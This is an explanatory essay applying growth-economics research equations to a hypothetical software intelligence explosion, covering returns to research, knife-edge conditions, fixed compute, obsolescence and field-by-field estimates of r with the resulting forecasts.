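# When Does Self-Improving Software Double at a Steady Rate? Growth Models of a Software Intelligence Explosion

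## How growth economics models research that builds on itself

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence that sustains itself without more computers or human researchers. It would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the AI research, better software gets more of that work out of the same machines, and the extra work improves the software further. I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion", as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

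Self-improving software could lead to an intelligence explosion, but progress will fade if improvements get harder to find faster than the extra research can find them. Between these two cases, software keeps doubling at a steady rate. The outcome depends on a few numbers, and people trying to predict it have taken most of their tools from growth economics, the field that studies why living standards keep rising. Economists in that field had already spent decades studying the stock of ideas, which also contributes to its own growth.

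### Three ways for a stock to grow

A stock, written here as A, is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a tank or the number of known designs for an engine. Its rate of change, dA/dt, is the amount added per unit of time, and its growth rate is that amount as a share of A. A stock of 100 that gains 7 in a year has a growth rate of 7 percent a year. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate gives the doubling time, about ten years here.

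If the growth rate stays constant, so does the doubling time. This is exponential growth, or steady doubling. The table shows three stocks that all start at level 1 and reach level 2 after one year. Its entries are years since the start.

| Level reached | Steady doubling | Stalling | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 1.875 |
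| 32 | 5 | 31 | 1.94 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 1.998 |

The stalling stock gains one unit every year. It has no ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so its growth rate falls towards zero. Each doubling of the accelerating stock takes half as long as the last. The first takes one year, so the doubling times 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to two years, and in the model the stock becomes infinite at year 2. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

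Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must slow the growth before the date when the model predicts this. The curve may still describe a large rise before then well, much as an exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic that later runs out of people to infect.

All three columns follow the formula dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant. Doubling A multiplies its proportional growth rate by 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The steady column has p = 1, the stalling column p = 0 and the accelerating column p = 2. Growth stalls for any p below 1 and ends in a singularity for any p above 1.

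### The research equation

Most models of AI research start from an equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas. For AI, it is the software level, meaning the accumulated improvements that let a given computer do more. E is research effort, meaning the effective amount of research labour at a given time. A larger value of the constant δ (delta) makes progress faster but does not turn a stalling path into an exploding one.

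The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when simultaneous research effort rises by 1 percent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because some researchers chase the same result and all of them have to coordinate, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is ½, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

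β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get. Two effects pull against each other here, and Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, has a picture for each. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, who then stand on the shoulders of their predecessors. But research can also resemble fishing in a pond with a limited number of fish, where the easy catches go first. β is the net result. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows it most clearly:

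growth rate of A = δ E^λ A^(−β)

So β is the percentage fall in the growth rate when the level is 1 percent higher and effort is unchanged. If β is between 0 and 1, a researcher still adds more each year than a predecessor did, but not enough more to keep the percentage gain constant. At β = 1 the yearly addition stays the same, as in the stalling column of the table, and above 1 it shrinks.

The effect of A need not take the form of a fixed power. Jones begins with an unspecified function of the stock and then chooses a power for simplicity. The size of β also depends on how progress is measured. Measuring it by the square of A instead of A itself halves β, although the research is the same. But this kind of change cannot turn a positive β into zero.

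### Constant researchers or ever more of them

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, used the equation with λ = 1 and β = 0. With those values the growth rate is δE, so a fixed number of researchers keeps ideas doubling at a fixed rate.

Romer reasoned that an engineer today produces more than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on a hundred more years of solved design problems. He then assumed that this advantage grows in exact proportion to the stock of designs, and acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result". He made this assumption because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking, the mathematics was convenient, and he mainly wanted to study what makes growth faster or slower, for which the far future hardly mattered.

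In Romer's equation, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so a research workforce that expands every year should keep raising the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that industrial economies have not grown this way. US income per person has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year for about 150 years, according to Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, while the resources going into research have risen exponentially.

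Jones's repair was to let β be positive. A fixed team then no longer produces steady doubling. If A starts at 1 with a growth rate of g, a constant research effort gives

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

which rises without limit but at a growth rate that keeps falling. To hold the growth rate up, effort has to grow. Suppose it grows at a constant rate n. Effort then pushes the growth rate of A up by λn percent a year, while the rising level pushes it down by β times A's own growth rate. The two balance when

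growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n

and the balance corrects itself. If A grows faster than this, ideas get harder more quickly than researchers arrive, and growth slows. If A lags behind, the extra researchers gain ground and growth picks up.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, written r. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times the stock of ideas doubles for each doubling of effort. If r is 2 and the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, ideas double every 10. If the number of researchers stops growing, each doubling of ideas takes longer than the last. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, draws the same conclusion for whole economies, because his model cannot sustain exponential growth in income per person without population growth.

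### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for a positive β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of many industries by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided the growth rate of some measure of progress by the research effort behind it and tracked this ratio, which they call research productivity, over time. Under Romer's assumptions, the ratio should stay constant.

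Computer chips are an example. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled on a regular schedule since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping that pace has required a growing research workforce. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The same decline appears in crop yields, in medical research on cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual firms. Jones puts the typical decline at about 5 percent a year, which halves research productivity in a little over a decade. He also reports that, with no duplication penalty (λ = 1), the study implies a β of about ¼ for chips, 1 for firms and 3 for the US economy as a whole. With these values, keeping the growth rate constant while the level doubles would take 19 percent more research effort in chips, twice as much in the typical firm and eight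 times as much in the whole economy. Some of that spread comes from differences in what is measured, since doubling the density of a chip is a much smaller feat than doubling the productivity of a nation.

Not everyone accepts this reading. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that tracked US firms' patents over 45 years. The study found that patents per unit of research input have risen, and that the link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth has been positive and fairly steady. If patents are a good measure of new ideas, researchers have not become less productive at finding them.

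The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Rising patent output per researcher is consistent with any β below 1, and the growth rate can still fall because the new patents add to a larger stock. The approach of Bloom and colleagues is also the closer match for AI software, because the models use the percentage rate at which efficiency improves, which a patent count does not measure. Still, the dispute is a good reason not to apply a β from the wider economy to software.

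### Romer's knife edge

Economists call a condition a knife edge when a result holds at only one value of a parameter and different kinds of results occur above and below it. Romer's β = 0 is an example. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls toward zero if β is 0.1, and the stock reaches infinity at a finite date if β is −0.1.

Apart from the data, Jones was bothered that Romer's version requires past discoveries to affect research "in a very specific fashion". There are good reasons to think that old ideas help researchers and that researchers find the easy ideas first. But there is no obvious reason why the help should exceed the depletion by exactly the amount that keeps percentage gains constant forever. If the population grows, even that exact balance doesn't produce steady growth, because growth then speeds up without end.

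Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) report the same complaint about Romer's model and others like it, but argue that the theory is more general than it appears. A practical reply is that small departures from β = 0 make a sharp difference only in the very long run. If the first doubling takes a year and the team stays constant, the tenth doubling takes about 1.9 years with β at 0.1. With β at −0.1, it takes a little over half a year, and the singularity arrives just before year 15. Over the first three or four doublings, either path would be hard to distinguish from steady doubling in noisy data. Jones grants that Romer-type models should fit reasonably well if the true value is close to the one they require.

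Jones's own model avoids that knife edge because it gives steady growth for every positive β, but only if research effort grows exponentially. Population growth can supply this, since births tend to rise with the number of people. But Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since the Second World War to population growth. He attributes the rest to rising education and a growing share of workers in research, neither of which can rise forever.

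That finding suggests that a straight line on a chart doesn't prove an underlying law. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* calls it an "incredible coincidence" if wars, tariffs and educational booms happened to add up to a constant growth rate. On Jones's accounting, something close to that did happen, because several temporary trends rose smoothly enough to look permanent. A long run of regular doublings in software could arise the same way.

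### When the stock of ideas sets the number of researchers

So far the number of researchers has come from outside the equation, but for most of human history it depended on earlier ideas. In Jones's account, roughly, a small population might need a thousand years to find an important new idea. The idea raises output, more children survive, and the larger population needs only 800 years to find the next one. If the gain from each idea is large enough to offset the limited supply of land, growth speeds up over the millennia. The research equation can produce this acceleration even with a positive β, because E now rises along with A.

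The acceleration ended when richer families began to have fewer children. More ideas no longer led to more people, and growth levelled off. Growth had seemed headed for a singularity until this fall in births, which the simplest version of the model leaves out. Automated research labour would connect A to E again, through software instead of births.

### Why software moves first

In these models, software covers everything that improves what an AI system can do with given hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* lists training techniques, architectures (the designs of the neural networks) and the way programmers implement algorithms. Software also includes better training data and better code for running the finished system. A common measure of the software level is the computation saved. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation,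 the software level for that task has doubled.

Software stands apart because it is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Romer put this property of ideas at the centre of his theory. He named software as an example, and noted that the cost of copying a design is trivial compared with the cost of creating it. A company that finds a faster algorithm can put it on every machine it owns within days. Some improvements take longer, because a new training method helps only after someone has trained a new system with it, but even these don't have to be built again for each computer.

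Hardware is rival, meaning that a processor busy with one job is not free for another. Doubling the number of processors requires manufacturing them, building places to house them and finding the electricity, which usually takes years. Ord therefore treats the stock of computing hardware as constant, assuming it would grow much more slowly than software in a feedback loop. Epoch AI does the same and considers this conservative, since any new hardware would add to research effort.

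Holding hardware fixed also lets a modeller study what software can do alone. But the assumption is realistic only while software improves much faster than hardware. If software took several years to double, the modeller could no longer ignore the chips that companies bought in the meantime.

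## The basic model: automated researchers on a fixed stock of computers

Suppose that AI systems do all of the research and the number of computers never changes. Research effort then depends on how many computers there are and how much research each one can do. Epoch AI uses the simplest formula for this:

E = CA

Here C is compute, the stock of computing hardware, and A is the software level, in this model the research work that one unit of compute supplies. If better software doubles A, the same machines do the work of twice as many researchers.

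*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such a workforce could be from the number of tokens (word fragments) that language models can produce. OpenAI alone has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. If new software halved the computing needed for each day of research, the same computers could do the work of 40 million researchers.

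The formula assumes that research effort adds up across copies, which may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, then making AI systems more capable should raise research effort by more than E = CA implies. Ord calls the basic model a model of a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI developers could also work on making their systems more intelligent.

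It would be a safer lower bound if research needed only thinking. Epoch AI warns that the formula leaves out experiments, which may still need as much compute as before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that an explosion is much harder to get if research labour is a poor substitute for compute.

### Three outcomes

Putting E = CA into the research equation gives

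dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

A 1 percent rise in the software level now supplies 1 percent more research effort, which raises the growth rate by λ percent. It also makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. The growth rate therefore rises with the software level if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

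To solve the equation, let A be 1 at the start and write g for the starting growth rate, δC^λ. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays at g:

A(t) = e^(gt), with a doubling time of ln 2 / (δC^λ)

The doubling time does not depend on A, so the thousandth doubling takes as long as the first.

If r is below 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (β−λ)gt]^(1/(β−λ))

This is the path of a fixed human team with β−λ in place of β. Automation therefore offsets part of the growing difficulty, and the effect can be large even when growth stalls. For example, if β = 1, λ = 0.8, and the software level starts growing at a rate that would double it every year if that rate held, then after 20 years a fixed human team has raised the level about 15-fold and automated researchers have raised it about 760-fold. Steady doubling would have raised it about a millionfold.

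If r is above 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 − (λ−β)gt]^(−1/(λ−β))

which becomes infinite at the date

t* = 1 / ((λ−β)δC^λ)

Ord finds such dates by adding up the time each small gain in A takes. This total is finite when λ exceeds β.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software progress currently takes to double the efficiency of AI training. After nine doublings and about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The formula puts the singularity only two months later. The value of λ is odd, because a λ above 1 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as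 fast, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect.

Epoch AI sets aside the case r = 1 as a knife edge, mentioning it only in a footnote. Unlike the steady path in Jones's model, the steady path at r = 1 does not correct itself after a lucky run of discoveries, because the run makes ideas harder to find but also adds to research effort. The software level ends up higher, and the growth rate is the same as before. If r is above 1, the lucky run speeds up growth further.

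### What each doubling has to supply

Research effort may not rise in exact proportion to A. A more general version replaces A with an efficiency function ν(A), the amount of automated research that one unit of compute supplies at software level A:

E = C·ν(A)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ ν(A)^λ A^(−β)

For the growth rate to stay constant, ν(A)^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. That happens only if

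ν(A) = c·A^(β/λ)

for some constant c. Since β/λ is 1/r, software with r = 2 needs an efficiency function that rises with the square root of A. With r = ½ it needs one that rises with the square.

The reason lies in how much research each doubling takes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the research equation for any path of research effort and find that A^β rises by βδ times the accumulated total of E^λ. If λ is 1, that total is the number of researcher-years, so each researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β. Doubling A multiplies A^β by 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as many researcher-years as the last.

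If β is ½, for example, successive doublings require 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83 units of research. To complete each of them in a year, the workforce has to grow by 41 percent per doubling. On a fixed stock of computers, all of that growth has to come from the software, so doubling is steady only if each doubling supplies just enough additional research to complete the next one in the same time. When λ is below 1, some of the additional effort is duplicated work, and the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) per doubling instead.

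Tadepalli uses the efficiency function ν(A) = cA^η, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in research per unit of compute from a 1 percent rise in A. Software then doubles at a steady rate if λη = β. If λη is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last. With an efficiency function of another shape, the condition can hold at one software level and fail at another, so growth may speed up for a while and then slow down.

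In *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Maxwell (2012) reached a version of this condition without growth economics. "Foom" is forum slang for a sudden explosion in AI ability. Maxwell argued that smooth exponential growth, or something slower, was a serious possibility. Each possible software improvement multiplies performance by some factor and has some difficulty, and an AI would start with those that offer the most gain for their difficulty. Maxwell divides this ordered list into tiers, each of which doubles software quality. The doubling time is steady if each tier is about twice as hard as the one before. Growth is slower than exponential if the difficulty more than doubles from one tier to the next, and faster if it less than doubles.

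The factor of two comes from Maxwell's assumption that an AI can divide the search for improvements perfectly among its processors, so that λ is 1. If the processors duplicate some of each other's work, tiers that double in difficulty are too hard for steady doubling. With λ at ½, each tier must be only 41 percent harder than the last. Maxwell did not claim to know how the difficulty rises, and compared the question to asking whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task.

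When r = 1, the doubling time stays constant, but it can be short or long. In Maxwell's example, an AI equal to all the world's AI researchers arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research. It adds one more year's worth of progress in its first year, or about 1.3 percent, so its software takes more than half a century to double. The pace is this slow because Maxwell measures software in years of past research, which makes human progress look linear. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

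A commenter replied to Maxwell that software performance measures efficiency, which has a maximum. Any given task and machine has a best possible program, so a program that is 25 percent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. This is right for a fixed task, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. The limit rules out doubling forever, but its practical importance depends on how many doublings remain. Nobody knows that number, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat it as uncertain in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

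### Why the exponent depends on the units

The software level has no natural units, as Tadepalli points out. Two laboratories could measure the same progress differently and find different values of β.

Suppose the first laboratory measures A as research per unit of compute, so that E = CA. It finds that λ and β are both ½, which means its software doubles at a steady rate. The second laboratory measures training efficiency, T, which doubles when training a system of a given ability takes half as much compute. If T = A², T doubles twice each time A doubles, so the second laboratory finds the same λ but a β of only ¼. Steady doubling then requires research per unit of compute to grow as T to the power β/λ, which is ½ instead of 1, and this condition is met because A is the square root of T. Both laboratories conclude that growth is steady, although T doubles twice as often as A.

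In general, the boundary lies at r = 1/η. It lies at r = 1 only if doubling the measured software level also doubles the supply of research. The second laboratory's r is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, and its software doubles at a steady rate. Using r = 1 as the boundary would wrongly classify its growth as explosive.

Existing estimates of r for AI research have this problem. According to Chan and colleagues, they use training efficiency, and nobody knows how similar the returns would be for inference efficiency, the amount of computing needed to run a finished system. Better inference efficiency directly increases the number of automated researchers, whereas better training efficiency yields more capable systems. To get back to E = CA, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". Epoch AI similarly warns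 that r = 1 has no special meaning for its own estimates for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, because they measure how much computing or data it takes to train a system.

Replacing A with its square or square root changes only the exponents, but replacing it with its logarithm changes the kind of growth. Ord's example is the Elo scale for chess players, which is the logarithm of a measure based on the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure for which exponentially growing research effort should eventually produce exponential progress. For self-improving software, research per unit of compute has the further advantage of being the quantity that feeds back into the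 research.

### How close is close enough?

Exact equality of λ and β is another knife-edge condition, although Ord notes that it looks so unlikely partly because modellers have assumed a power law. As in Romer's model, if λ and β are nearly equal, growth follows almost the same path over a limited range as it would if they were exactly equal.

If λ−β is 0.05, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.05, so each doubling time is about 3.4 percent shorter than the last. After ten doublings, when the software is about a thousand times better, the doubling time has shrunk by about 29 percent. The table compares this case with other values of λ−β, for software whose first doubling takes one year.

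| λ−β | Change in doubling time, per doubling | Doubling time after ten doublings (years) | Time taken by ten doublings (years) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | +15% | 4.0 | 20.2 | none |
| −0.05 | +3.5% | 1.41 | 11.7 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.05 | −3.4% | 0.71 | 8.6 | year 29 |
| 0.20 | −13% | 0.25 | 5.8 | year 7.7 |

The rows for −0.05 and 0.05 differ by only about three years over the first ten doublings. Current measurements could easily be too imprecise to detect a drift this small. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A 29 percent change in that halving time would fall well within the interval.

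How quickly the doubling time drifts depends on the difference between λ and β, so their ratio, r, is not enough to determine how long growth will look steady. At r = 1.2, ten doublings shorten the doubling time by 29 percent if λ is 0.3 (a difference of 0.05) and by 65 percent if λ is 0.9 (a difference of 0.15). For the same r, growth stays closer to steady when λ is lower because heavier duplication of effort weakens the feedback.

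The chess program Stockfish is an example with r below 1. Erdil and colleagues found best-fitting values of 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β, which put r at about 0.82. If self-improving AI had the same values, its growth would slow only gradually, with each doubling taking 6 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years, compared with 10 at a steady rate.

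### More hardware speeds up the clock

In the basic model, compute appears only in the factor C^λ, which multiplies δ. Like δ, compute can therefore change how fast software improves, but not whether its growth is exponential, slower than exponential or faster than exponential.

A change of clock makes this exact. Let τ (tau) be C^λ times ordinary time. Measured in τ, the equation becomes

dA/dτ = δ A^(1+λ−β)

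and C has disappeared. A larger stock of computers takes the software through the same levels in the same order, only sooner. Doubling C speeds up the clock by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 and 1.41 if λ is ½. With λ at ½, a singularity that would have come in year 10 comes in year 7.1, and steady doublings that took a year take 8.5 months. A stalling path goes through each stage sooner but still stalls. The result also holds for any efficiency function, provided that research effort is C multiplied by something that depends only on A.

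Doubling the number of computers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while making the software twice as good multiplies it by only 2^(λ−β). Both changes double research effort, but finding the better software uses up some of the easier ideas.

Extra hardware speeds up growth without changing its kind, but the size of the lead it produces depends on r. Suppose two laboratories start with equal software and share no discoveries, but one has four times as many computers. If λ is ½, the larger laboratory makes the same software progress in half the time. At r = 1, it completes two doublings for each one at the smaller laboratory, and its relative lead grows without limit. If β is ¾, r is about 0.67, so growth slows at both laboratories and the lead levels off with the larger one's software 16 times better. Above r = 1, the larger laboratory reaches its singularity in half the time, when the smaller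 one has made only finite progress.

### Two variants in which hardware matters more

The clock result requires every term in the equation to contain the same factor of C. Two simple changes, both illustrated with invented numbers, break this condition.

The first adds human researchers. If they supply a fixed amount of labour L, in the same units as the AI labour, total research effort is

E = L + CA

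Tadepalli derives a sum of this form for the maximum research that people and machines could supply together. AI labour overtakes human labour when A reaches L/C, so doubling the hardware halves the software level at which this happens.

Growth does not have to speed up at that moment. While humans do most of the research, better software adds little to total effort, but ideas still get harder to find. If r is above 1, growth slows until AI supplies a share 1/r of the research, then speeds up. With r at 1.25, that share is 80 percent, or four times as much AI labour as human labour.

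Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI that does the work of another 100, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4. Software growth slows until AI labour has grown 40-fold, which takes a little over five doublings of the software. By then the growth rate has fallen to about half its starting value. An observer might reasonably conclude that the research was running out of improvements to find, although in the model growth then accelerates to a singularity. With twice the hardware from the start, growth reaches its low point one doubling earlier, at a rate 32 percent higher. The slowdown comes from holding human labour fixed, so a real laboratory that kept hiring could avoid much of it.

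The amount of hardware still does not determine the long-run outcome in this variant. If r is below 1, growth stalls no matter how many computers there are. At r = 1, the human contribution becomes negligible and the doubling time settles at ln 2 / (δC^λ), as it would without the human researchers.

The second variant lets software become obsolete. Code may stop working with newer systems, for example, or training data may go out of date. If a fraction w of the software level is lost each year, then

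growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β) − w

With obsolescence, the growth rate at r = 1 is δC^λ − w, which is positive only if the stock of computers is large enough. For example, with λ = ½, if research adds 20 percent a year and obsolescence removes 10 percent, the software level grows by 10 percent a year and doubles every 6.9 years. Doubling the hardware raises research's contribution to 28 percent a year and shortens the doubling time to 3.8 years. With a quarter of the original hardware, research just replaces what is lost, and with any less the software gets worse.

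When r is below 1, the software level settles where new research exactly offsets obsolescence. Ord describes the general case, in which a damping term starts small and eventually cancels all further progress. Adding computers raises the level at which software settles. If λ = ½ and β = ¾, doubling the hardware quadruples that level.

Above r = 1, there is a critical software level instead. Software that starts above this level explodes, while software that starts below it decays because there is too little research to offset the losses. More hardware lowers the critical level. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, for example, doubling the number of computers lowers it by a factor of 32, so one laboratory's software could be heading toward a singularity while the same software decayed at a laboratory with half as many computers.

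At the current pace of AI research, the rate of obsolescence would have to be very high for this to matter much. If software doubles every 4.5 months, a loss of 10 percent a year is barely noticeable. With λ at ½, such a loss would cancel a laboratory's progress only if the laboratory had almost 400 times fewer computers.

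## What measurements say about the returns to software research

Nobody has yet left AI research entirely to AI on a fixed stock of computers, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. When research effort grows at a constant rate, software eventually grows r times as fast. Researchers therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

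Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make a very rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large datasets. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though they advise treating this figure with a lot of caution.

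The division is exact only if software grows steadily. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the general rule. If g_A is the growth rate of software and g_E that of effort, then

rate of change of ln(g_A) = λg_E − βg_A

The ratio g_A/g_E is lower than r if software progress sped up during the years measured, and higher than r if it slowed down.

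Even a perfect estimate of r does not give λ and β separately. To separate them, researchers need data on how progress responds when effort rises and falls.

### The estimates, field by field

The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have made the old version equally strong. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. According to Epoch AI, the estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so r is probably below 1 but could be above it.

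For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started from a broad range of plausible parameter values and updated it on that average. They measured effort by the number of people who had published in the field. The central estimates were all above 1, but none was significantly above it. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result because its data are much better.

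The most recent estimates in the table come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Chan and colleagues report their results for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | computing time saved in play | tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.54 to 1.12 |
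| Computer vision | computing saved in training | authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | solver efficiency | authors | 1.1 | includes 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | training data saved | authors | 1.6 | includes 1 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | solver efficiency | authors | 3.5 | includes 1 |
| Three AI subfields | training efficiency | authors | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09; 0.38 to 2.71; 1.07 to 3.21 |

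The intervals for computer vision and the three AI subfields are 90 percent intervals. Only one interval in the table lies entirely above 1, and it is for one of Ho and Whitfill's three subfields.

Many of the central values are above 1, but almost all of them rely on author counts, and Ho worked on both sets of estimates, so they are not independent evidence for an explosion. If author counts grow more slowly than real research effort, all the values based on them are too high.

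Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it by judgement. They raise it to a range of about 1 to 4 to account for kinds of progress missing from the data. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because hardware was growing when researchers collected the data but would be fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

The two ends of the lower range lead to very different outcomes. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.5, growth slows, and software is 13 times better after a year. If r is 0.7, a value Eth and Davidson use as an example, growth also slows, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 2, software improvement reaches infinity in the model in less than three and a half months.

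### How the 17-month forecast works

The forecast by Chan and colleagues of a tenfold faster pace after about 17 months uses the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A tenfold rise takes log₂(10)/(λ − β), or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The first lasts 4.5 months and each later one 76 percent as long as the last, so the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

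By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the doublings continue forever, the 0.76⁹ term drops out of the formula and the singularity arrives after 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months.

The two dates are close together for a simple reason. In the basic model with r above 1, the growth rate at time t is

g / (1 − t/t*)

where g is the starting growth rate and t* is the date of the singularity. The pace has doubled when half the time to the singularity has passed, and it is ten times as fast when 90 percent has passed. This holds for any λ and β that produce an explosion. Here the pace doubles after 9.5 months, becomes tenfold after 17 and reaches a hundredfold before month 19. The software is then more than 100,000 times better than at the start, so the power law has to hold over a very large range for the last part of the forecast to mean anything.

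The forecast also depends on the unusually high λ, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The next table changes only λ and β, keeping r at Chan and colleagues' value of about 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Pace ten times as fast (months) | Singularity (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 | 26 |
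| 0.70 | 0.51 | 32 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 54 | 61 |

If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, the acceleration takes years instead of months, even with the same returns to research. That is still fast compared with any other technology, but it leaves people much more time to notice it.

The starting pace matters too, since halving the first doubling time halves every date in the table. The 4.5-month doubling time is based on recent progress, when people did most of the research. Eth and Davidson guess that the first systems able to do all of the research would shorten it to a month or two, because so many copies could work at once. If the first doubling takes one month, Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β imply that progress would be ten times faster in less than four months.

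Chan and colleagues also warn that these equations, which economists have tested on growth of a few percent a year, may fail for enormous amounts of research labour. Some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available.

### Counting researchers and measuring progress

A count of published authors is a crude measure of research effort. It doesn't account for how good the researchers are or how much of their time they spend on the problem. The count also depends on how the field is defined. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helps, while a broad one includes people whose work doesn't.

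The estimate of r depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its level, so a count that always includes exactly half of the researchers still gives the right r. The estimate is wrong if the number of uncounted researchers grows at a different rate. Suppose software improves by 30 percent a year and the number of authors grows by 20 percent. The estimate of r is then about 1.5. But if total effort grew by 30 percent because the number of uncounted researchers grew faster, the true value is 1.

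Cunningham and colleagues propose a better measure of research effort. It averages the growth of researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI assistants, weighted by what a company spends on each. If companies buy the mix of inputs that gets them the most research for their money, each input's share of spending shows how much 1 percent more of that input adds to effort. But AI companies have not published these shares.

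Measuring progress by training efficiency instead of the efficiency of running a finished system could also change r a great deal. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months. Eth and Davidson cite a more informal analysis, which found that the cost of running a model of given performance had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021.

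If the same research effort produced both trends, an r based on running costs would be more than twice as high as one based on training. This comparison overstates the difference, because running costs also fell as hardware became cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson estimate that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. Using that figure instead of 8 months would still raise r by a third.

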